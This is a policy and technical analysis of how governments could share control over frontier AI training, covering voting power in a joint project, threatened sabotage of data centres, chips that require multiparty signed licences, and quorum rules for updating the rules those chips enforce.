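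Major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. In the early years, if only the founders had votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67, or 78%, and would meet the two-thirds voting threshold alone. It would still need the consent of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it. The plain-English treaty at the end of the plan omits this headcount requirement, so the United States could take even major decisions alone until non-founders held more than 11 of the 100 possible votes.

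With the headcount included and only the founders voting, 93 combinations can pass a major decision. The United States is decisive in all 93, so it has a veto, yet its power index is only 25%. Each other founder is decisive in 35, which gives it an index of about 9% and no veto. A government that wants to know whether it can block a decision should therefore calculate the blocking group before it looks at a power index.

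Forethought's plan gives the founders other than the United States more power over the hardware than over the approval vote. It would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and install kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders could access. If any leader could use the switches alone, each would have a technical veto over every run in the project's data centres, and the effective cap there would be the lowest limit that any of the nine insisted on. If several leaders had to act together, the number required would be the size of the smallest blocking group. Either way, the switches couldn't stop a run that the United States carried out elsewhere.

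### What voting power leaves out

Both indices assume that governments decide independently. In practice they form alliances, which can change the result completely. In the example with twelve votes and a quota of 8, the three small members have 27% of the power between them. If they agree always to vote together, they in effect become a third member with 4 votes and have a third of the power. If the two large members do this instead, they can pass whatever they like, and the small members have no power. Forethought notes that Intelsat's committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Much of the bargaining must therefore have happened before anyone counted votes.

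A member's ability to leave also affects what the others will concede. Under the 1964 treaty a country could withdraw with three months' notice, but the Europeans had no satellites good enough for a rival network. They considered threatening to build one, realised they couldn't, and accepted American terms for the time being, but they insisted on a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. The 40% cap followed from that renegotiation.

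American allies would start from a better position in AI because of their place in the chip supply chain. Forethought lists threats they could make, including withholding chips and chipmaking machines, supplying China instead, or building a rival "Airbus for AGI". Forethought admits that many of these look far-fetched at present. Even so, the Netherlands would have more power than its share of the vote, since a veto over supply doesn't depend on anybody's quota.

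The government that the rule restricts most has the strongest incentive to leave. In the example with five equal votes, a government that wants runs of 10²⁸ FLOP is limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 times less, if permission must be unanimous. If it leaves and takes its chips, the cap applies only to the four governments that least wanted to exceed it.

### Threatened sabotage

States that can't outvote a rival may still be able to threaten it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the major powers to threaten each other over superintelligence, in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance through AI disables the project before it succeeds,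 rather than retaliating afterwards.

Sabotage could start with covert interference that spoils a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the chip supply chain and cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Either the damage or the fear of it may restrain development.

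This is a permission rule that requires unanimity, except that only states able to carry out the sabotage have a vote. If all five governments in the example had the means and the will to enforce their limits, the cap would be 10²⁴ FLOP. If only those with limits of 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ did, the cap would be 10²⁶. Small states that together hold many votes in a treaty might have none here, while a hostile state outside the treaty would have a full vote.

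In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a straightforward case for expecting such threats. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons fast enough to overpower everyone else, and that Russia, for example, would never rely on an American promise not to do so. They add that today's AI projects are easy targets, with enormous data centres, weak security and fragile supply chains, and they regard sabotage in these circumstances as self-defence.

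Critics doubt that the threat would be believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable but AI advances in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. A developer could also rebuild or move its training run elsewhere, and the saboteur has to fear retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, so China would risk a great deal by attacking an American data centre.

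Hendrycks and Khoja do name one red line: a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers. That line depends on what the computers are doing, not on how many FLOP a training run uses, so a rival would have to see inside the data centre to know that someone had crossed it. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise, citing much the same American nuclear threat. They observe that nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never defined exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. The example supports both sides, because it shows that vague threats can deter, but this threat would also deter a state considering sabotage of American AI.

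Poor visibility is the more serious weakness. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains, a state could miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack without cause. A rapid advance would make this worse. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to attack earlier and on weaker evidence, or lose its veto.

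Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, calls the likely result of MAIM a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also notes that whoever reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack and so override the other side's veto. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't make the threat of attack a more reliable limit on training.

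The two camps therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and to add inspections and other checks so that each side can see what it might need to stop. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and wants American sites hidden, dispersed and defended in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

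Complete hardening would end the coercive veto, and limits on training would then depend on votes, signatures and supplies. Partial hardening could be more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that projects may become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage while remaining exposed to missiles. A rival would then have to either accept a training run or start a war to stop it.

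## Chips that need several governments' permission to run

A state can hold a veto over a rival's data centre without missiles or hackers if the chips inside won't run without its signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a design for such chips called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG, but the design is detailed enough to trace how a permission would pass through the hardware.

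### How a chip would check its permission

In a FlexHEG, a small extra computer called a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. Permission to run takes the form of an operating licence, a short file that states which chips may run, what they may do and until when.

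Suppose the United States, China and the EU agree that chips in large data centres need a licence from at least two of them. The process could go like this:

1. The factory stores three public keys, one for each party, in every guarantee processor. Each party keeps a matching private key secret.
2. A data centre operator applies for a 90-day licence. Each party that agrees signs the file with its private key.
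3. The operator delivers the licence to the chips. Any channel will do, even a memory stick, so the chips can stay off the internet.
4. The guarantee processor checks each signature against the stored keys. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts no party twice.
5. If there are two valid signatures and the licence is still in date, the AI chip works. Otherwise the guarantee processor blocks it.

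Governments stop a chip by letting its licence expire rather than by sending a stop signal, because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block the signal. Petrie and colleagues call expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

The length of a licence determines how much computation a developer can still do after a government changes its mind. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a data centre could do 6×10²⁵ FLOP in a week and 7.8×10²⁶ in 90 days. The 90-day total is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so a government that changed its mind just after signing a 90-day licence would be too late to stop a run of that size. Shorter licences let governments stop a run sooner but make more work for operators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a one-way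 connection that lets files in and nothing out.

A thief who broke into a chip couldn't forge licences, because the chip holds only the public keys. But they could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit. To prevent this, the enclosure could contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. Sensors would detect the change and destroy the AI chip, for instance with a surge of voltage from a capacitor. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. Cooling makes the enclosure harder to design, because it has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a gap for tools.

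A simpler enclosure would only show that someone had opened it. That may be enough for inspectors who want to know how a country has used its chips. A permission scheme needs a destructive enclosure, because a government that no longer minded being caught could open a simpler one and keep using the chips without permission.

### Separate signatures or a shared one

A digital signature is a number that the signer calculates from a document and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. If someone alters even one character of the document, such as a digit in the expiry date, the check fails.

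A chip can require several signers in two main ways. In a simple multisignature scheme, each party signs separately and the chip counts the valid signatures. In a threshold signature scheme, the group has a single public key, and each party holds a share of the private key. Any k parties can calculate a signature together without assembling the private key. The chip then checks one ordinary signature, which usually doesn't reveal who took part.

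Separate signatures and a threshold signature can require the same number of parties to approve or block a licence, but they differ in what they reveal to the others. If three of five governments secretly licensed a site, anyone who obtained the licence could identify them from separate signatures, whereas a threshold signature would prove only that three of the five had agreed.

Threshold signatures make it easier to change the membership, because the parties can issue new shares for the same public key instead of giving every chip a new list of keys, as separate signatures require. However, the old shares still work until their holders delete them, and no government can be sure that a rival has deleted its share. The parties would also have to generate their shares jointly, because a party that created the private key and then divided it could keep a copy and license any chip by itself.

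Petrie and Aarne's sample code counts separate signatures, which is probably the better method for rival governments. Threshold signatures would be more useful within each government. For example, the United States could divide its own key among several agencies so that no single official could sign and losing one office wouldn't destroy the key.

### Three designs and what they can stop

The most selective design is a shared start switch, which requires permission only for large training runs. Sastry and colleagues include multiparty control of risky runs among their options for enforcement, though they disagree about which options would be desirable. They compare it with the locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent a crew or a thief from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. A data centre would have all the chips for a large run but couldn't start it until several parties had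 unlocked the switch. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear codes come down one country's chain of command, while the parties to a start switch might be enemies.

A start switch also has to detect that a run is large, which is much harder than checking a licence. The guarantee processors must add up work across thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate figure for every contributing chip and send the whole list along with the data. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

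Developers could try to evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, then loading the partly trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To slow them down, the chips could reject outside data unless an auditor confirmed seeing it at least three months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take at least 30 months.

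A simpler and more drastic option is to require an operating licence for any use of a chip. Petrie and colleagues mention versions that need signatures from every government in a set, from a majority of them or from any one. If all three parties in the example had to sign, each could switch off everybody's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, the chips would stop only when all three refused.

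*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents "any one may sign" as a protection against abuse. The rule would protect an unpopular country as long as one signer was willing to license that country's chips. But each signer could always license its own chips, so the rule would let the signers restrain other countries if they all agreed, without restraining the signers themselves.

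The same report describes the opposite arrangement, in which rival blocs can each disable much of the other's compute. They wouldn't be expected to do this often, but the ability is meant to give a country that is falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, as the threat of sabotage does under MAIM.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed the third design in *d/acc* (2025), a post on his website. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let the hardware keep running only if it received all three required signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with any military. Consumer devices would be exempt.

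The three signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies couldn't authorise one machine without authorising the rest. Buterin prefers this because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. In case the signers pass the week's signatures privately to a favoured few, he suggests the chips could also require proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

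Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He would support the scheme only if he thought making people legally liable for harm wasn't enough. He also calls it a stopgap, because a job that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

With three signers, and operating licences that name particular chips, the designs give these powers:

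| Design | Who can stop one large run | Who can switch off one country's chips | Who can switch off everyone's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start switch, all must sign | Any signer, before it starts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Operating licences, all must sign | Any signer, by stopping the chips | Any signer | Any signer |
| Operating licences, two must sign | Any two signers | Any two signers | Any two signers |
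| Operating licences, any one may sign | All three together | All three together | All three together |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | Nobody, without stopping everyone | Nobody, without stopping everyone | Any one of the three bodies |

A signer that can block one large run through a start switch can block all of them. The chips would still be available for smaller projects and for running existing models.

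### If a signer refuses during a war

Suppose the United States and China go to war, the EU stays neutral, and China refuses to sign for American chips. If all three must sign, those chips stop within 90 days, along with any hospital or power company systems that depend on them. The United States would presumably refuse to sign for Chinese chips in return. The country that relied less on AI, or had more chips without the mechanism, would have the advantage.

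*International Security Applications* considers a worse case, in which a state has secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips. It can then stop signing for everyone else, which shuts down its rivals' data centres while its own keep running. The state might see this advantage as a reason to start a conflict.

If two signatures are enough, the EU decides whose chips run. It can sign for both sides, and then China's refusal has no effect, or it can sign for neither. If it signs only for the United States, China can't run its chips and the EU has in effect entered the war. If any one party's signature is enough, the United States and China each license their own chips and keep running them, so the scheme does nothing to slow an AI race between them at the most dangerous time.

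Under Buterin's scheme, international bodies would hold the keys, and neither side in the war would have one. But these bodies have offices in particular countries and depend on governments for money and staff. If one of the three refused to sign, or an attack destroyed its only key, industrial AI hardware would stop worldwide within a week, including in countries not involved in the war. Dividing each body's key among offices on several continents would protect against an accident or a bomb, but not against a deliberate refusal.

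A start switch would do the least immediate damage. China could block new American training runs above the limit, but existing models would keep working, including those used in hospitals and weapons. FlexHEG chips could do something similar with a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that remain permitted after a licence expires. It might always allow small clusters of chips and let users run models that the signers had already approved. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests limiting the veto to chips for research and development, and argues that such a veto might be desirable because AI development affects everyone.

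That seems the most promising way to make the veto survivable, but it has a technical drawback. The signers must not be able to force users to replace a baseline ruleset, because they could use the replacement to take away the guaranteed uses. Any loophole in the baseline would therefore be hard to close.

### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering, with or without a guarantee processor, is in the third category because it lacks working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use, but that is only one component. Across the field, Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, including enforcement built into chips, are among the least mature.

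Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, then four more years to deploy them widely enough. Petrie and Aarne think that FlexHEGs could displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. On that timeline, a company that began in December 2026 would reach this point between 2030 and 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the mechanism into every new chip.

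A basic licence could arrive sooner, because chipmakers could change the firmware of existing chips, the built-in software that controls the hardware, to require regular permission. This would be enough for an operating licence but not for a start switch, which also has to count operations. It would also be less secure. An attacker with physical access might disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the firmware's signature, causing it to accept a version without the licence rule.

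### Breaking the locks

Guarantee processors would have to withstand attacks by governments, which have more money and time than ordinary thieves. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating for physical protection under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

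Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the locks through the AI chip instead of relying on one guarantee processor. Each chip would contain thousands of security blocks that check licences independently. They would generate a new random number for each licence request so that an operator couldn't reuse an old reply. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have many more locks to defeat, but the blocks would be exposed, with no single enclosure around them.

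Ansari replies that the locks needn't be unbreakable. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency make it hard to divert uranium unnoticed, even though they don't make it physically impossible, and AI hardware could aim for the same standard. This is reasonable in peacetime but helps much less in wartime, when a government may not care who notices.

Strong locks can make cheating more attractive. The FlexHEG reports include a simple model in which keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% risk of ending in catastrophe. A state with probability p of winning after it cheats can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × p, so cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement only if p is above about 74%.

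If the agreement relied on inspections alone, the other side could start racing as soon as it discovered the breach. The cheating side might then have a 60% chance of winning, for an expected value of 0.81, and would do better to comply. If the other side's chips stayed locked for months, that chance might rise to 80% and the expected value to 1.08, making cheating the better choice. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why *International Security Applications* judges inspection agreements likely to be more stable in general than locks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a form of inspection that uses devices to copy network traffic and repeats calculations to check a developer's account of its computing. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, but the system could not stop a training run.

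### Sabotage and stolen keys

Saboteurs could turn the mechanisms that disable chips against the chips' users. They might exploit a deliberate flaw in the guarantee processor, or drill into enclosures so that the sensors destroy the hardware inside. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also propose publishing the design and having experts from different countries take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it.

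Another defence is to fit three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. That protects against one dishonest supplier, although Petrie and Aarne note that it also gives saboteurs more components to attack.

The signing keys must also be protected from theft and destruction. If k of n signers must approve, forging a permission would require stealing k keys, and blocking one would require destroying n − k + 1, assuming there were no backups. With three signers, requiring all three signatures is the safest rule against theft but the most vulnerable to destruction. If any one signer can approve, a single stolen key could license every chip. Requiring two of three is a compromise, because an attacker would have to steal two keys to forge a permission or destroy two to block one.

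### Chips without the mechanism

The AI chips already in use contain no guarantee processor. American companies own most of that computing power, so in the scheme's early years a refusal to sign would probably hurt other countries more than the United States.

The older chips would quickly become a small share of total computing power if that total kept growing at its recent pace. According to Epoch AI, the total from Nvidia's chips has been doubling every ten months. If every new chip had the mechanism, the old ones would make up half of the total after ten months and an eighth after 30. Buterin's goal of being able to cut compute by 90% would become possible after about 33 months, and a 99% cut after about 66. A factory that kept making unlocked chips would delay both dates.

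Owners could also add the mechanism to chips they already have. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card that connects the chips to the rest of the data centre, so that a guarantee processor can check the traffic that passes through the card. They think this retrofit could be in use within two to four years if integration goes smoothly. The retrofit would be easier to remove than a built-in processor, and it would require the owner's cooperation.

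*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world instead of changing the chips. Inspectors would record a digital fingerprint and a timestamp for all data that passed through, and could later ask the operator to account for it. This works with chips of any age, but a government that wanted to stop a run would still need someone to cut the power or turn the customer away.

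## Who may change the rules that chips enforce

A training limit that suits today's AI will soon be out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP will allow models that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set. Engineers will also find bugs in the software that enforces the cap. Someone therefore has to be able to change the rules on chips already in use.

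A chip's ruleset is the set of rules it enforces on the computations it runs. For example, a chip might refuse any training run above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. A ruleset generally applies to all chips, whereas an operating licence can apply to particular ones. The ruleset is part of the firmware, so changing it requires every chip to install an update.

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed that several parties jointly sign updates to the rules that chips enforce and broadcast them at regular intervals. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which a rule needs signatures from any M of N authorised people, and likens it to a vote in parliament.

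### Signing, expiry and extension

Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme for rival states. The factory stores the public key of each approver, a state or bloc, in every chip, and the chips accept an update only if every approver has signed it. There would probably be only a few approvers, all with real bargaining power. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid update locks. If the approvers can't agree on a new update in time, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

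Requiring all approvers to agree makes the rules hard to change, so a new rule should reflect wide agreement about a danger rather than one group's politics. A larger and more varied set of approvers strengthens this protection but takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie add that the most risk-tolerant approver in effect decides how strict the rules are.

The most permissive approver decides whether a restriction is added, but the most cautious one decides whether it is removed. If chips enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example of five governments, the most permissive government will veto any cut and the strictest will veto any increase. The same is true of any other starting cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, so the approvers could be stuck for years with whatever cap they first agreed on.

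Each version expires because owners could otherwise decline to install the next one. Governments could instead ask owners to prove which version they run, and threaten retaliation against those who fall behind. But an owner might install the new version, prove it, and then go back to the old one. If the chips block a return to the old version, a state can delay its own update until everyone else has installed theirs, and then it alone can break the new rules because it still runs the old version. Expiry limits that delay to the time left on the old version.

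The expiry date also depends on a clock that the owner can't tamper with. Petrie and Aarne, in their companion report on the hardware, consider counting the chip's working cycles instead, but an owner could then save up time under the old rules by leaving chips idle. The first versions might expire after only a month, because they are the most likely to contain bugs.

Without extensions, one approver could refuse to sign the next update and wait for every chip to lock. It could demand almost anything in return for its signature.

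### Why major states would want a veto

The main alternative to unanimity is to require only k of n votes to change the rules. Larger states might get more votes, and even multinational companies might get some. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject this unless each has enough votes to block new rules alone.

The proposed blocking share of n − k votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule, is one vote too low. The correct figure is n − k + 1. If a new rule needed 9 of 12 votes, a state that relied on the proposed formula and bargained for 3 votes would be one short of a veto.

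A state without a veto would be at risk even though the same rules apply to everyone. The others could agree on a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly in that state. They might do so over a political quarrel, or to make a leading country share its technology.

Some governments might see this as an advantage, because it would let a large majority restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. A state might agree to the arrangement if it couldn't tell whether it would be the one restrained. But the United States has good reason to expect that it would be, because its companies own most of the world's AI compute.

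Small states would have little reason to join if only the major ones could approve rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small states act together as one approver. The bloc would then need its own voting rule. If 30 small states decided by majority, any 15 of them could withhold the bloc's signature and block a rule that all the major powers wanted.

Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes. Rewriting the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. An update could also change who approves later updates and how many of them must sign. Changes to the list of approvers need at least as much agreement as anything else, because if four governments out of five could alter it, they could remove the fifth and then pass whatever it had been blocking. If every member must agree, none can be expelled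 against its will, but a government that collapses or loses its key blocks every later update, including the one that would replace it.

Changing the list of approvers also causes a technical problem. A chip that has spent two years in a warehouse still has the old list, so it would reject an update from the new approvers and accept one from the old. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, had to solve a similar problem in networks of computers that change their voting rule while running. A computer that checks an old decision against the new rule may reject a valid decision and stall, or accept one that never had enough votes. Gnan and colleagues tie each decision to the rule in force when the computers made it. A chip could similarly install missed updates in order and check each against the list in the previous update.

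### Deadlock, hostage-taking and secret extensions

If the approvers can't agree on new rules, extensions keep the chips running under the old ones. As algorithms improve, an unchanged cap allows more capable models, so a long deadlock favors the approver that wants the fewest restrictions. Without extensions, a deadlock would favor the strictest approver, or whichever would be harmed least by having its chips locked.

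Deadlock is more dangerous when the firmware has a security hole. Fixing the hole requires an update that every approver must sign, including a state that may be exploiting it. If that state refuses, the others can either extend firmware they know is broken or let it expire, which locks their own chips while the cheating state keeps using its chips. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of falling so far behind could make many key states reject such an agreement.

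Letting a majority approve repairs would stop any one party from vetoing them, but a chip can't easily distinguish a repair from a new rule. It can check that a number stays within an agreed range, as in Petrie and Aarne's example, but not whether a thousand lines of new code only fix a bug.

Extensions make it harder, but not impossible, for approvers to hold the chips hostage. If extending the rules takes e signatures out of n, the chips lock once n − e + 1 approvers refuse to sign. For example, if an extension needs two of three signatures, any two approvers could threaten to lock the chips unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, since it could force a reluctant approver to accept more safety or a fairer division of AI's benefits.

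Making extensions too easy creates the opposite problem. Suppose any two of five approvers can extend a ruleset, and the current ruleset caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and expires on 31 March. On 1 March all five sign a replacement with a cap of 10²⁶. Two of them then secretly extend the old ruleset by 90 days for a hidden data centre. At 10²⁰ operations a second, the site can do 7.8×10²⁶ FLOP during the extension, nearly eight times the limit on everybody else's training runs. The two can then sign another extension. The hidden chips are working correctly, but they cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

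Chip owners can also keep using old rules after new ones are agreed, without cheating. If the approvers extend the old ruleset on a Monday and agree on a new one that Friday, owners can ignore the new one until the extension runs out, so extensions should be short.

A secret extension takes e colluders, and hostage-taking takes n − e + 1. As with passing and blocking a decision, the two numbers always add up to n + 1. With five approvers, the choices are:

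| Signatures needed to extend (e) | Colluders needed for a secret extension | Refusals needed to lock every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A majority rule (e = 3) is the only one that protects against every pair of approvers. But it gives the two abuses equal weight, and they probably aren't equally bad. A shutdown is public and normally stops the hostage-takers' own chips too, whereas a secret extension benefits everyone who takes part. That is a reason to require four signatures out of five, provided a temporary shutdown wouldn't be a disaster.

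### Four approvers, one of them faithless

Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem in networks where an attacker may control some of the computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group.

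The same fraction appears with approvers. A faithless approver is one that might sign two conflicting documents or refuse to sign, whichever suits it. Suppose up to f of the n approvers are faithless, and q signatures are enough either to pass a new ruleset or to extend the old one.

Any two groups of q approvers chosen from the same n share at least 2q − n members. If this overlap is larger than f, it includes at least one honest approver, who won't sign both the new ruleset and an extension of the old one, so the two can't both get enough signatures.

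If f of the n approvers may be faithless, the honest ones must be able to act even when all the faithless ones refuse, so the number of approvals required, q, can be at most n − f. Any two groups of that size share at least 2(n − f) − n, or n − 2f, members. This overlap must be more than f to guarantee that it includes an honest approver, so n must be more than 3f. According to Gnan and colleagues, the most widely used rule in computer systems that tolerate faithless members is still 2f + 1 votes out of 3f + 1.

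If one of four approvers may be faithless, updating or extending a ruleset takes three signatures. Suppose D is faithless, and A, B and D sign a stricter ruleset while C holds out. If D then offers to help C extend the old ruleset, they have only two signatures, because A and B won't join them. If D refuses to sign anything, A, B and C can still pass updates and extensions.

Three approvers aren't enough to withstand one faithless member, D. If two signatures were sufficient, D could sign the new ruleset with A and an extension of the old one with B. If all three had to sign, D could block everything by refusing. Withstanding two faithless members takes seven approvers, so five or six can withstand only one, the same as four.

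Different thresholds for updates and extensions change what one faithless approver out of four can do alone:

| Signatures to update | Signatures to extend | Can it block new rules? | Can it secretly extend old rules? | Can it lock every chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | No | No | No |

An engineer would choose the option in the last row, but major states probably wouldn't, because it would give them no veto over new rules. Engineers design fault-tolerant systems to work around a refusal as if it were a breakdown, but the right to refuse may be a government's main reason to join.

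Extensions need fewer signatures if every approver keeps a veto over updates. According to Vukolić's *The Origin of Quorum Systems*, Gifford was the first to use separate groups for writing and reading data, and required only that every writing group overlap with every reading group. Updates and extensions can work in the same way. If u of the n approvers sign an update and e sign an extension, the two groups share at least u + e − n members. In Aarne and Petrie's plan every approver signs an update, so the overlap is e. With f faithless approvers, extensions are then both available and safe if e is more than f but at most n − f, which is possible whenever n is more than 2f. Five approvers with e = 3 can withstand two faithless ones, though any one approver can still block a new ruleset.

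It may also help to distinguish approvers that would cheat from those that would obstruct. Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, consider computers that try to bring about conflicting decisions but otherwise keep the system running because they profit from it. Suppose ten approvers require eight signatures for an update and seven for an extension. Any eight approvers and any seven share at least five members, so even if four approvers signed both, they couldn't put conflicting rulesets into force. Up to two approvers could refuse to sign without stopping an update. If both decisions required seven signatures, the system could tolerate at most three faithless approvers, whether they cheated or obstructed.

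This works only if the parties who might cheat want the system to keep running. Malkhi and colleagues argue that attackers usually gain nothing by stopping a system, which is plausible for a payment network. But a state that is losing an AI race might gain a great deal by stopping everyone's chips.

The approvers sign their messages digitally. According to Lamport's note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, 2f + 1 members are then enough to tolerate f faithless ones. That result also requires messages to arrive on time. *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) explains that, even with signatures, more than 3f members are needed if an attacker can delay messages for long enough. A faithless member can then tell two groups opposite things, and each group decides before hearing from the other.

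The operator of a hidden data centre can also keep a new ruleset from its chips, because the operator controls which files reach them. Buterin's idea of making chips require proof that signatures appeared on a public blockchain would stop the approvers from extending the old ruleset in secret, though the operator could still withhold the new one.

A safe quorum is harder to design when some approvers are allied, because allies might cheat together. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, allowed for an attacker compromising computers under the same administration together. The general requirement, which *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) calls the Q³ condition, is that no three of the groups that might fail together include every member between them. Seven independent approvers can withstand any two dishonest ones. But if they belong to blocs of three, three and one, and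 any bloc might cheat as a whole, there are in effect only three approvers, and no choice of quorum is both safe and able to make progress.

### Stopping an approver from signing twice

One remedy for secret extensions is to have chips prove remotely which ruleset they are running and block rollbacks to an older one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists firmware restrictions with this kind of rollback protection among its tools for treaties. For example, such firmware might block training across more than 16 chips.

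A chip can refuse an old version only if it has a record of the newest one it has installed. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that this requires memory that nobody can reset or an outside service that tracks versions. Detecting a reset doesn't fully solve the problem. *Rollbaccine* (2025), which studies such attacks on stored data, points out that detection turns the attack into a denial of service. A saboteur might therefore use a reset to stop someone else's chips.

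Version checks also miss any chips that inspectors can't reach. A state could falsely report a shipment missing and install the chips in a secret data centre, where they would never receive the new ruleset. The approvers might respond by denying operating licences to missing chips, but each would then have to convince the others that it hadn't secretly signed one. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a signature doesn't exist would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key.

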